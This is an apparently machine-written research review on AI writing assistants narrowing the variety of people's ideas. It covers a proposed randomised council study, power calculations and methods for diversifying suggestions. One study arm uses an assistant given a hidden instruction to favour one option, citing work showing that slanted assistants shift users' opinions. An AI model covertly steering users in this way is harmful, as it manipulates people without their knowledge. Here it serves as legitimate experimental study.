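Sampling a model shows what would happen if everyone copied its answers. Nguyen and colleagues used this method to produce the texts for their copying condition, where variety fell most.

In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, 91% of the people who had AI for a short story, and 83% of those who had it for a product pitch, asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were strikingly alike, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". But few people submitted a draft unchanged, and their edited texts varied much more than the drafts, though still less than texts by people without AI. People with more AI experience relied on it more and produced more similar texts, so a study of beginners could underestimate convergence among regular users.

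People who see ideas from the same assistant do not always produce measurably more similar ideas. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, asked 460 people to think of creative uses for objects such as a tyre. Some of them saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object. As a group, these people's ideas were about as varied as those of people without help, though the researchers had expected them to be more alike. Participants seem to have preferred their own ideas, and they did not all see the same seven, because the researchers drew each list from a pool of 20.

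Another group saw strategies for coming up with uses, but no uses themselves. Each person's ideas in this group were more alike than those of people without help, and remained so when they later worked alone on a new object. Sampling a model's ideas would not reveal this effect, because the model gave this group no ideas. In contrast, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) reports that variety rose when people saw AI ideas mixed in with other people's.

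Stage one also doesn't measure the variety of ideas each person considers. An assistant could suggest a different measure to every resident and score well above parity, yet still lead each of them to stop at one idea. A low ρ is a good reason to improve the assistant before testing it on people, but stage two is still needed when ρ is high. Azad and Baten recommend using the test to decide which versions are worth the expense of a study with people.

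### Stage two: a randomised study with five groups

Suppose the council recruits residents to write about local questions and assigns each of them at random to one of five groups.

| Group | What participants get |
|---|---|
| No assistant | A blank page |
| Static list | A blank page beside a list of the assistant's ideas |
| Neutral assistant | The assistant as the developer plans to release it |
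| Opinionated assistant | The same assistant with a hidden instruction to favour one option |
| Own ideas first | Time to list options alone, then the neutral assistant |

"Neutral" means only that nobody has told the assistant to take a side. Comparing the neutral group with the people who have no assistant shows the product's overall effect. The other three groups help explain that effect.

If the static list has the same effect as the neutral assistant, the ideas themselves are probably responsible. If the assistant has a larger effect, how it delivers them also matters. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, people read the list only before writing, so in this test it should stay on the screen while they write. The lists should also differ between people as much as the assistant's suggestions do, because seeing the same list might make people's ideas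 converge for a reason unrelated to the assistant. A simple way to do this is to run pilot sessions with the neutral assistant and give each person in the list group the ideas that came up in one of them.

The opinionated assistant serves partly as a check on the study. Jakesch and colleagues, among others, have shown that a slanted assistant can change people's views. If people who use the opinionated assistant make the same choices as people writing alone, the study may be too small to detect an effect, or the writing task too short to produce one. Finding no effect of the neutral assistant would then be weak evidence that it has none.

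People who list their own ideas before using the assistant spend longer on the question, which could lengthen their lists regardless of what the assistant does. The other groups should therefore have the same total time to think and write.

Jo and Raghavan assigned people to groups in blocks, which kept the groups equal in size. They also required people to work in full-screen mode, where they could not switch tabs or paste text from elsewhere. Without such restrictions, some of the people with no assistant will use one of their own, and the difference between the groups will shrink. Jo and Raghavan also found that people with AI wrote more varied product pitches when offered a bonus for originality than when offered one for quality. The council should avoid rewarding either variety or speed, and could instead promise to read every letter, which is closer to the real situation.

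### What to measure, and when

The main outcome is the number of different options a participant lists after writing, when the letter and the suggestions are no longer on the screen. A list from before the writing makes the comparison more precise, but if participants make it immediately beforehand, every group comes up with its own ideas first. In Jo and Raghavan's short-story experiment, everyone had up to five minutes to plan without AI, because the researchers wanted to study its effect on writing rather than on coming up with ideas.

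The council could collect the earlier lists two weeks before the writing session. Making a list even that early might fix some ideas in people's minds, so a randomly chosen quarter of each group should skip it. If their later lists are much like everyone else's, making the early lists probably had little effect on the later ones.

After the final free list, participants take a recognition test, in which they read a new list of options and tick the ones that had come to mind. The list should include options that people proposed in stage one, options that only the assistant suggested, and a few unlikely decoys. If people with the assistant list fewer options but tick just as many, they may have thought of the missing ones and not bothered to write them down. If they both list and tick fewer, the evidence for narrowing is much stronger. Before the recognition test, participants should also name,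 in their own words, the one option they would choose.

Finally, everyone repeats the task without an assistant some weeks later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a workable timetable. Its 124 participants judged moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with a model a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. For the council's study, the repeat should include the original question, to test whether people have since thought of options they missed, and a new one, to test whether the assistant has changed how widely they search.

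Some evidence suggests that such an effect can last. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks for a week, about half of them with ChatGPT on the middle five days. A month later, when everyone worked alone, the average similarity between answers was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others, although the two groups had started nearly equal. In the follow-up, students suggested uses for only one object, a sponge, so a few students with similar ideas could account for much of the gap.

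### How many people the study needs

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers must decide how small a difference would still matter. Suppose they settle on half an option per person, and a pilot suggests that the number of options people list has a standard deviation of 1.5. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two averages:

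n = 2 × σ² × (z_1 + z_2)² / δ²

Here n is the number of people per group, σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. z_1 is 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. z_2 is 0.842 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is

n = 2 × 1.5² × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.5² ≈ 141.3

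or 142 people per group after rounding up. Five groups need 710 people who finish the study. If a fifth of participants drop out before the end, the council must recruit 142 / 0.8, or 178, per group, which makes 890 in all.

The calculation is for a single comparison. If the researchers compare each of the other four groups with the group with no assistant, they have four chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by four, which raises the requirement to 201 people per group. They could avoid that increase by choosing one main comparison in advance, most sensibly the neutral assistant against no assistant, and treating the others as secondary.

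Secondary comparisons may need more people. For example, the difference between the assistant and a static list of its ideas is likely to be smaller than the difference between the assistant and nothing. Detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many people, so detecting a difference of a quarter of an option takes 566 people per group. Adjusting for the earlier lists reduces the number needed. If they have a correlation of 0.6 with the later ones, detecting a difference of half an option takes about 91 people per group instead of 142.

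The standard deviation matters just as much. *Timing Matters* (2025) compared people who used a language model from the start with people who first came up with ideas alone. The first group wrote an average of 3.9 supporting ideas (standard deviation 2.3) and the second 5.6 (standard deviation 4.3). With 60 participants, this large gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). If the council's participants varied that much, detecting a difference of half an option would take about 757 people per group. Naqvi and colleagues recommend using a pilot to estimate how much people vary, but not how large the effect will be, because a small pilot can easily exaggerate the effect.

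The assistant may reduce the number of options people list even if the result is not statistically significant. With 142 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.35 options on either side of the measured difference. If people with the assistant list 0.2 fewer options on average, the interval runs from −0.55 to +0.15, so a loss of half an option remains possible. If the measured difference is zero, the interval excludes a loss that large.

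### Comparing variety between groups

The sample-size formula works for individual variety because each participant supplies one number. Group variety is measured across everyone's options together, so 142 people writing on one question produce only one number. The researchers have to resample the participants to estimate how much that number could vary by chance.

If each of the 142 people lists three options, the resulting 426 options are not independent observations, because one person's three options come from the same memories and interests. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) handles the same problem by resampling whole respondents, which keeps each one's answers together. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison of online communities, likewise resamples the communities, not the pairs, and recalculates all the distances each time.

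For the council's study, the researchers could draw the same number of participants from every group, since larger groups usually mention more rare options. If people drop out and the smallest group has 120 left, each draw should take no more than 120 from any group. The researchers could then pick one option at random from each selected person's list and calculate the effective number of options. They could repeat the whole process a few thousand times and average the results, so that no single draw has much effect.

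To test the difference between two groups, the researchers can shuffle the group labels among participants many times, repeat the whole calculation each time, and see how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the real one. For a confidence interval, they can resample participants with replacement, so that some people appear more than once. They should then leave out any pair made up of a person and their duplicate, because it would count as perfect agreement.

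Kumar and colleagues estimated group variety from 150 draws of seven ideas and applied the same significance test to it as to participants' individual scores. With 15,000 draws, almost any difference could become significant on this test, even though no participants had been added. Samples of seven are also too small to provide much information about rare options.

### Signs that something has gone wrong

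Suppose letters written with the assistant are more alike than the others, but the difference disappears after the researchers adjust for length. Length may be the whole explanation, or the assistant may lead people to stop early and mention fewer options, in which case the adjustment hides a real effect. The free lists can help distinguish these cases. If the lists are equally long and varied in both groups, the assistant probably changed the letters but not the options people considered. If people who used the assistant also wrote shorter lists, the researchers should not dismiss the letters' loss of variety as a matter of length.

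Coders can also distort the results. A coder who recognises the assistant's style and expects narrowing may be quicker to treat two of its proposals as the same. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers, removed identifying information and used raters who did not know the purpose of the study. These are good precautions, but the wording may still reveal which group an answer came from. To test for this, researchers can give a coder 100 answers, half of them from people who had the assistant, and ask the coder to guess the group for each. Someone who cannot tell will usually get between 40 and 60 right. If the coder gets 75, another person should restate every proposal in plain words, and a new coder should code the restated versions.

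Having too few topics is harder to notice, because the statistics can still look precise. All the slogans in Azad and Baten's test were for one smartphone, so the confidence interval for GPT-5.4 reflects uncertainty about slogans for that phone, not slogans in general. An assistant might narrow people's ideas about traffic but broaden their ideas about libraries. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of Wikipedia's language editions, resamples the 30 concepts in each subject area to check whether its results depend on which concepts the researchers picked. The council could resample its questions in the same way, but two or three questions would be too few.

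With more topics, fewer people write about each one. If each of the 142 people in a group writes about one of twelve topics, there are about twelve people per topic, which is enough to calculate how often two people's options differ but not to show that a rare option has disappeared. A reasonable compromise is to use six topics and have each person write about two of them in random order, which gives about 47 people per topic in each group.

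The researchers should also compare how many people leave each group, and why. If the people with the most ideas find the assistant annoying and quit, those who remain will list fewer options on average, even if the assistant hasn't changed how many options anyone considers. Naqvi and colleagues point out that recruiting more participants does not correct this kind of bias.

### Narrowing, broadening or redirection

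Before the study, the researchers should write down which results would count as narrowing. In this invented example, people writing alone list an average of 3.0 options each and have an effective number of 8.0 as a group. The table gives the averages for the neutral assistant, and every difference is larger than chance would explain.

| Options per person | Effective number for the group | Interpretation |
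|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 6.0 | Narrowing for individuals and the group |
| 2.4 | 8.0 | Narrowing for individuals only |
| 3.6 | 6.0 | Broadening for individuals, with convergence |
| 3.6 | 9.5 | Broadening for individuals and the group |
| 3.0 | 8.0 | No change in variety, but possibly redirection |

Redirection means that people consider different options but no fewer of them. The researchers can measure it by comparing how common each option is in the two groups:

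R = ½ × Σ |p_i − q_i|

where p_i is option i's share of all the options listed by people without the assistant, and q_i is its share among people with it. Suppose people without the assistant mention speed bumps, a camera, a road closure and the traffic lights in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With the assistant, the proportions are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Variety is exactly the same, but R is 0.4, so 40% of the mentions have moved from one option to another. Two random halves of the same group would also differ a little, so the researchers should compare R with the values they get after shuffling the labels.

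If R is no larger than chance and variety is unchanged, but more people choose speed bumps, the assistant has changed people's preferences but not the options they consider. An opinion survey would detect this change but might miss all the others.

The remaining groups help show how to address a loss. If people narrow their options only with the opinionated assistant, its slant is the likely cause. If the neutral assistant also narrows them, except when people list their own ideas first, the cause is probably the timing of the suggestions. If the static list narrows options as much as the assistant does, a different interface is unlikely to help, and the developer should work on the suggested ideas themselves.

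Narrowing is not always harmful, so traffic engineers should also rate every option without knowing which group proposed it. If the people with the assistant list fewer measures but just as many workable ones, the council has lost little of use, unless the missing measures include the one the engineers rate highest.

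## Making the assistant's suggestions more varied

If testing shows that the suggested ideas themselves reduce variety, the developer can change what the assistant offers. One option is a longer list of ideas, although giving everyone the same list helps each person far more than it helps the group.

Suppose four neighbours writing alone each think of two traffic measures, all different. An assistant could show all four the same ten ideas, including their original eight. Or it could give each neighbour three ideas that none of the four had thought of and that nobody else receives. Assume each neighbour considers their own ideas and everything the assistant shows them.

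| | Options per person | Options for the group |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2 | 8 |
| The same ten ideas for everyone | 10 | 10 |
| Three different ideas for each person | 5 | 20 |

The shared list gives each neighbour five times as many options but adds only two to the group's total. In a larger town, it could reduce the total. If 100 residents would think of 30 measures between them but now consider only the ten on the list, the council has 20 fewer to choose from.

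The assistant doesn't have to keep track of who has seen what. If it draws three ideas at random for each person from a pool of 40, then 20 people will see about 32 of the 40 between them:

40 × (1 − (37/40)^20) ≈ 31.6

Getting a model to produce a varied pool of suggestions is hard. According to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, some methods for adding variety soon produce repetitive suggestions, and others give every user the same type of "creativity".

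### Different personas for different people

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) argues that the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment converged because everyone's AI ideas came from the same prompts. Wan and Kalman had a model invent ten characters with different backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, such as Carlos, a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean. GPT-4o then wrote 30 story plots as each character. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, plots by different characters averaged 82.9, compared with 87.4 for plots by the same character and 91.0 for 30 plots from a plain prompt like the original experiment's.

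The personas may not explain all of that gap. The plain plots came from an older model, GPT-4, in 30 separate requests. Each character's plots came from a single request for a list, and a model writing a list can avoid repeating what it has already written.

Wan and Kalman then offered people plots drawn at random from the 300 and analysed 97 short stories. The table shows how much offering AI ideas changed the stories' similarity to their group's average.

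| Ideas on offer | Doshi and Hauser | Wan and Kalman |
|---|---|---|
| One | +0.87 | −0.49 |
| Up to five | +0.72 | −0.36 |

The two decreases could easily be due to chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −1.4 to +0.5, so an increase as large as the original one is unlikely. This is fairly good evidence that AI ideas don't have to make a group's stories more alike. It is weaker evidence that personas made the difference, because nobody in the new experiment received plots from the plain prompt. Wan and Kalman also did not test whether the stories were more creative than those written without AI, the benefit Doshi and Hauser found for individuals.

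Personas can reduce the variety each person sees. Deng and colleagues point out that a persona stays in the conversation and influences every later idea. In their experiments, personas based on ordinary people made a model's sessions differ more from one another but the ideas within each session more alike. For example, a resident whose assistant writes as a keen cyclist might get five suggestions about bicycles.

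They countered this by having the model write short titles first, revise them to differ more from each other, and then expand them into full ideas. With both methods, the model's product ideas were more varied than people's. The result also held for newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. But it is about the ideas models produce, and people who read those ideas may still choose the same few.

### Personalisation

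An assistant can use facts about the actual user instead of inventing characters. If users differ, the suggestions they get should differ too. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) asked 331 people to write a marketing campaign for a fictional company selling lab-grown meat. Some had a generic assistant, and others had one that was given information about their psychological traits, marketing experience and how they liked to work.

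A language model, whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of human experts, scored the campaigns written with the fully personalised assistant about 0.6 points higher for quality, but they were no more distinctive. They averaged 52.3 on a scale where higher scores mean less similarity to the average campaign, compared with 53.7 for campaigns written with the generic assistant and 31.8 for those the AI wrote alone.

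Kelley and colleagues emphasise that personalisation did increase distinctiveness among the best third of campaigns, by about 20 points. But personalisation also affected which campaigns reached the best third, so the people compared there are no longer in randomly assigned groups, which makes the comparison less reliable than it looks.

Personalisation could easily narrow what one resident considers when writing the letter to the council. The personalised agents that chose films and books made more unusual choices for each person, but those choices were slightly less varied. A parent may get only ideas about the school run, although the group as a whole gains if other residents get different ideas. Personalisation also requires personal information that many people would rather not give to a council.

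### Several models

A council could give residents assistants from different companies. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested whether that would help. They asked 102 people and seven models, each from a different developer, for creative uses of objects such as a fork. Two models' answers were more alike than two people's, with an average distance of 0.459 compared with 0.738. When the researchers kept only one-word answers, to remove differences in phrasing, the gap shrank by about half, to 0.708 compared with 0.850.

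They also compared the seven models with five from Meta's Llama family. The average distance was 0.445 for the mixed group and 0.441 for the Llama group, so mixing developers added almost no variety.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similar overlap with 25 models and 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models, both from the same company, wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

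Similarity scores like these exaggerate how often models share an idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so two models with a similarity of 0.75 may have proposed different things.

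Counting the ideas directly still shows a lot of overlap. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and people may mention rivers just as often, but nobody has collected a matching set of human answers to check. Still, if 15 models all suggested speed bumps that often, giving each resident a different model would hardly widen the range of ideas the council receives.

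### Two assistants with different roles

A person can also work with two models that have different roles. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed short essays by 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative piece. Some wrote alone, some had a single general assistant (either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), and the rest had both models. For the argumentative essay, one model focused on counterarguments and persuasion and the other on logic and evidence.

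| | Similarity of ideas | Quality compared with no AI (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | – |
| One generalist | 0.748 | +0.33 |
| Two specialists | 0.737 | +0.23 |

Essays written with one assistant contained significantly more similar ideas than essays written alone, while essays written with two assistants did not. But the direct comparison between one assistant and two fell short of significance (p = 0.065), so these results don't clearly show that adding a second assistant helps. Using one assistant instead of none also had a small effect, reducing the average distance between ideas by about 5%.

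Essay quality did not differ significantly between the two kinds of help. GPT-5.2 rated the essays and had also advised many of the writers, so its ratings may have been biased towards essays that followed its own kind of advice. However, they agreed well with two people's ratings of a sample of the essays.

People with one assistant were the least confident about writing well on their own afterwards. Those with two were closer in confidence to the people who had no help. However, people with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and they found the help less useful than people with one did. One person with two assistants complained that suggestions from both models made them "less sure about my direction".

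Kumar and colleagues changed the number of models and their roles at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered. Using a single model for both roles would be cheaper and might work just as well, since different models tend to produce similar ideas.

### Raising the temperature

Much of the variety that a higher sampling temperature adds can be in the phrasing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared a model's answers at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6. Variety was 11% lower at 0.6 when measured with embeddings, but only 3% lower when measured by whether answers imply or contradict each other. Another setting was loosened at the same time, which may have hidden part of the effect. The training that turned the model into an assistant reduced the embedding measure by 62%, so adjusting the temperature is unlikely to reverse that loss. Deng and colleagues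 also found that a higher temperature did not close the gap between a model's ideas and people's.

A higher temperature also leads to more mistakes. If each word has a 1% chance of not fitting, a 20-word sentence has an 18% chance of containing at least one that doesn't fit. If a higher temperature raises the chance per word to 5%, the chance for the sentence rises to 64%. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found in *Control the Temperature* that in mathematical problems the extra mistakes come from random choices at a few sensitive points. They trained a small program to recognise those points and had the model take the most likely word there and sample freely elsewhere. This gave a better balance of variety and accuracy. A letter also has sensitive points, such as the name of the street or the speed limit.

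When an assistant suggests options, varying the ideas makes more sense than varying the words. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) has the model first pick a few keywords or a summary at a high temperature, then write the text around them. An assistant could first choose "retime lights", for example, and then write a careful sentence about it. When models wrote comments on news articles, a higher temperature in the first step produced more coherent comments for the same amount of variety.

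*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model reasoning in a mix of languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave answers about as varied as one reasoning in English at 2.0.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose changing only the prompt. For example, they ask the model for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, instead of one joke. They argue that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a set with probabilities produces a typical spread of jokes. A developer can increase variety further by asking only for answers with a stated probability below 10%.

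In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from asking for one at a time. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer at a time | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounts for nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered about 93% of them when asked for all the answers it could give, up to 100, and 87% when it also had to add probabilities. The probabilities may matter more for stories and poems, where the model can't work through a known set of answers.

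Whether the method helps the group depends on how the assistant uses the list. Suppose the model returns five traffic measures with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. If every resident sees the first one, the effective number of suggested options is 1. If the program draws one for each resident according to the probabilities, the effective number is about 3.1 (at q = 2), and if it draws all five equally often, the number is 5. The model has to write five measures for each one it suggests, which takes longer and costs more. Zhang and colleagues also found that quality dropped when they asked for too many answers at once, and that the basic version of their method reduced quality more in smaller models than in larger ones.

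Telling a model to be original is less dependable. Wenger and Kenett told their seven models to be imaginative, which raised the average distance between answers from 0.459 to 0.503. A longer prompt that promised $200 for the best score raised it to 0.576. But telling the models to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised it, to 0.492, so any unusual instruction may produce some of the increase.

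Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. It nearly tripled one embedding-based measure of variety, from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A developer who checked only the embeddings would greatly overestimate how well the new prompt worked. The most common idea became less dominant, but under the strongest rewordings the share of answers with no clearly classifiable idea roughly doubled, from 20% to around 40%.

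### Quality and false balance

More varied suggestions are not always better. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that raw measures of variety are misleading when many answers are poor. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers are already more varied than the human or other data they should match. In the sepsis experiment, an assistant that suggested treatments at random would have named a top-rated one at most 29% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians without assistance.

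Zhang and colleagues report that their method kept answers almost entirely correct, but the questions were like "Name a US state". It is much harder to check whether a road closure would work on a particular street.

A developer can limit the damage by screening out unworkable ideas before varying the suggestions. Suppose 10 of the 40 ideas in the pool are unworkable. If each resident sees three at random, 59% of residents will see at least one unworkable idea. If the developer removes those ten first, 20 residents will together see about 26 of the remaining 30, which is slightly more workable ideas than they would have seen without the screening.

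Screening also helps with false balance, where an assistant makes a weak option look as good as a strong one. Five proposals of equal length in the same confident tone look equally good. The probabilities from Zhang and colleagues' method would not correct this, because they describe how typical an answer is. Retiming the traffic lights might get 5% because few people write about it, even if it is the best option.

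Fixed roles can create the same problem. An assistant whose job is to supply counterarguments will supply them whether the proposal is weak or strong. In the experiment with two assistants, the researchers had told ChatGPT to do this, and one participant complained that it "just kept suggesting counterarguments". The assistant should be free to report that the objections to a well-supported proposal are minor.

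The screening can remove good options if it treats unpopular ideas as bad ones. A traffic engineer can reasonably rule out a measure that is illegal or would not slow any cars, but not "no change", which some residents may prefer after weighing the other options.

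## Choosing when and how suggestions appear

A developer who cannot change the model can still decide when, where and in what form its suggestions appear, and how many appear at a time. An employer or a council can also change the writing task. Since warning people about a slanted assistant did not stop it from shifting their opinions, changing what people do is more promising than giving them more information.

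### Before or after people list their own ideas

In *Timing Matters*, 60 people thought of reasons to support a health claim, such as the claim that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others could open it only after saving three ideas of their own. The second group's final ideas shared about 28% less wording with the AI's, by the researchers' measure, but the ideas within each person's list were not significantly more varied. Some of the lower overlap is automatic, because the second group wrote their first three ideas before they could see any of the AI's. The delay seems to have kept the AI from influencing those early ideas without clearly widening the range of ideas people considered afterward. The second group also took a little over two minutes longer on average (711 seconds instead of 575).

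*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such early ideas survive once an AI takes over the writing. The study used about 150 chains of contributors. A full chain produced a plan, a draft and two revisions, each revision following a review. The researchers compared 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately. When a person wrote the plan and AI did everything else, the stories were about as creative as those made entirely by AI but more varied, and the added variety lasted through the AI's drafting and revising. When people did the revising instead, variety also rose, but creativity fell. Having people write the draft or the reviews increased variety much less.

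These results favour having the person go first, but the comparison is with AI working alone. People who wrote every stage themselves also produced more varied stories than AI did. Nguyen and colleagues found that people's ideas written up by a model were less varied than a model's ideas written up by people, so handing all the writing to a model probably reduces variety in itself.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used the task closest to writing a policy memo. In the experiment, 393 Americans played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's proposal for dealing with water it had contaminated, in return for the city dropping its lawsuits. They had seven documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Depending on their group, they could ask a chatbot about the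 documents for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

The researchers counted the valid arguments in each essay and calculated the gap between the number for and the number against. If every argument supports one side or the other, the average number on an essay's weaker side is half the difference between the average total and the average gap.

| Chatbot available | All arguments, 30 minutes | Weaker side, 30 minutes | All arguments, 10 minutes | Weaker side, 10 minutes |
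|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 4.56 | 0.4 | 3.72 | 0.3 |
| Throughout | 4.42 | 0.5 | 3.26 | 0.3 |
| Last third | 5.25 | 0.9 | 2.58 | 0.3 |
| Never | 5.12 | 0.4 | 3.03 | 0.3 |

When people had 30 minutes to write an essay, those who worked alone for the first 20 and then got a chatbot made as many arguments as people without one, and their essays were significantly less one-sided. When people had only 10 minutes, a delayed chatbot came too late to help much, and those who had it at the start made more arguments. Delaying the chatbot therefore makes sense only if people have time to think before they get it.

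Participants had to write an essay accepting or rejecting one proposal, so the scores measured how many arguments they gave, not how many courses of action they considered. Thinking of a counter-offer did not raise a participant's score. Some participants may also have added opposing arguments without reconsidering anything. One had already decided and written the essay before consulting the chatbot "to strengthen my argument".

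### Before or after people choose

A delay can also be too long. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 148 teams of three design a product. Teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 reviewing their work. Some teams had a language model only during the search, and others only during the selection. Both groups used it about equally often.

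Teams that had the model while searching for ideas began selecting with about 20 distinct ideas, compared with about 4 for teams without AI. They narrowed these to fewer than three proposals, which experts rated more creative than those of teams that got the model later (g = 0.62). The later teams began selecting with as few ideas as teams without AI, then spent some of their time with the model searching again. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but with no detectable gain in creativity.

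Huang and colleagues argue that teams need to see AI ideas before they compare their options and commit to a few. This is compatible with *Timing Matters*, where both groups used the AI before anyone had to choose. Together, the experiments suggest an order in which people list their own options, the assistant adds others, and then people choose. However, if the model gave every team much the same ideas, variety across teams would have grown far less than each team's pool of options.

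### Telling people to think more widely

Asking people to think of more varied ideas is easier than making them wait, but it seems to do little. Deng and colleagues made a model's ideas more varied by having it start with short titles, but *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports that the same method had essentially no effect on people's ideas. The paper suggests that once someone has settled on a line of thought, an instruction to diversify does not easily change it.

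A more specific prompt might work better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes prompts that make users examine the assumptions behind an AI's plan, or ask "what if", before they can proceed. The experiment examines trust, overreliance and self-reported critical thinking, so it cannot show whether anyone considered a different plan.

### At the cursor or in a sidebar

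A suggestion at the cursor is easy to accept and hard to avoid reading, and Bhat and colleagues found that it can interrupt a thought. A sidebar is less intrusive, but people may not look at it. Both problems came up in *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, November 2026), which compared two levels of help with gratitude writing, an exercise intended to improve well-being.

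The 401 participants spent at least 15 minutes writing either a letter to someone they appreciated or a reflection on what they were grateful for. With the first kind of help, text appeared at the cursor when the writer paused for about a second. After one person typed a greeting and the start of a sentence, for example, the assistant offered "thank you for always being there for me", which would suit almost any recipient. With the second kind, a question appeared in a side panel after a 20-second pause, or sooner if the writer requested one. One question was about how a friendship had influenced the writer's experience of a hobby.

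People found the inline text more usable, but the questions better preserved their sense that the writing was theirs. Both differences were small. The kind of help accounted for about 2% of the variation in each rating. Some people overlooked the questions, and others complained that the inline text disrupted their writing.

The study doesn't establish that a sidebar preserves variety. Nobody wrote without an assistant, and Bui and colleagues didn't measure how varied the texts were. They used a language model to rate how deeply people disclosed their feelings, thoughts and personal information, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of help. The two kinds also differed in delay and content as well as placement. A fairer test of placement would show everyone the same sentence after the same delay, at the cursor for some people and in a sidebar for others.

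### One suggestion or several

Showing several suggestions helps only if they contain different options. Take the invented assistant from the testing example, which suggests speed bumps 70% of the time, a camera 20% and a road closure 10%. If it draws three suggestions independently, they contain an average of only 1.7 different options, and there is a 35% chance that all three are the same:

0.7³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³ = 0.352

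Texts still became more alike when writers could see five InstructGPT continuations at a time (Padmakumar and He) or ask for up to five ideas (Doshi and Hauser). Neither experiment tested several deliberately different suggestions against a single one at the cursor, which is the comparison a developer needs. More suggestions also take longer to read, and some physicians who saw two or three conflicting treatments found them confusing. A reasonable design to test would offer two or three clearly different options, each with a few words on when it makes sense.

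### Text to accept or questions to answer

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, directly compared different forms of AI help. In their first experiment, 486 people in Britain each proposed a new use for car parts such as cameras and sensors. One assistant rewrote the person's short initial idea. Another offered three alternative ideas, then three ways to develop the one the person chose. A third gave facts and analogies to help people find alternatives, then asked questions about the one they picked. Other participants had an ordinary chatbot or no AI.

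| Help | Variety across the group | Quality | Mental workload, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.379 | 2.96 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 | 58 |
| AI rewriting | 0.309 | 3.11 | 41 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.378 | 2.70 | 50 |
| No AI | 0.343 | 2.68 | 57 |

Variety here means the average distance, measured with embeddings, between a person's idea and the centre of the rest of their group's ideas. Rewriting took the least effort and gave the best ideas, but questions produced significantly more variety and improved quality too. The ordinary chatbot's high score may partly reflect some users straying from the task.

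The ranking changed in a second experiment, in which 640 people proposed products for students. This time suggestions beat one-step rewriting by a wide margin (d = 1.04) and questions beat it by less (d = 0.39), while the ordinary chatbot produced more varied ideas than questions did. Questions beat one-step rewriting in both experiments, so that result is more dependable than any general ranking of questions and suggestions. But the advantage may not come from the questions themselves. One participant wanted to use car cameras for video calls, learned from the assistant that the cameras could see in the dark, and changed the idea to a security system. In that case, learning a useful fact may have helped more than being asked a question.

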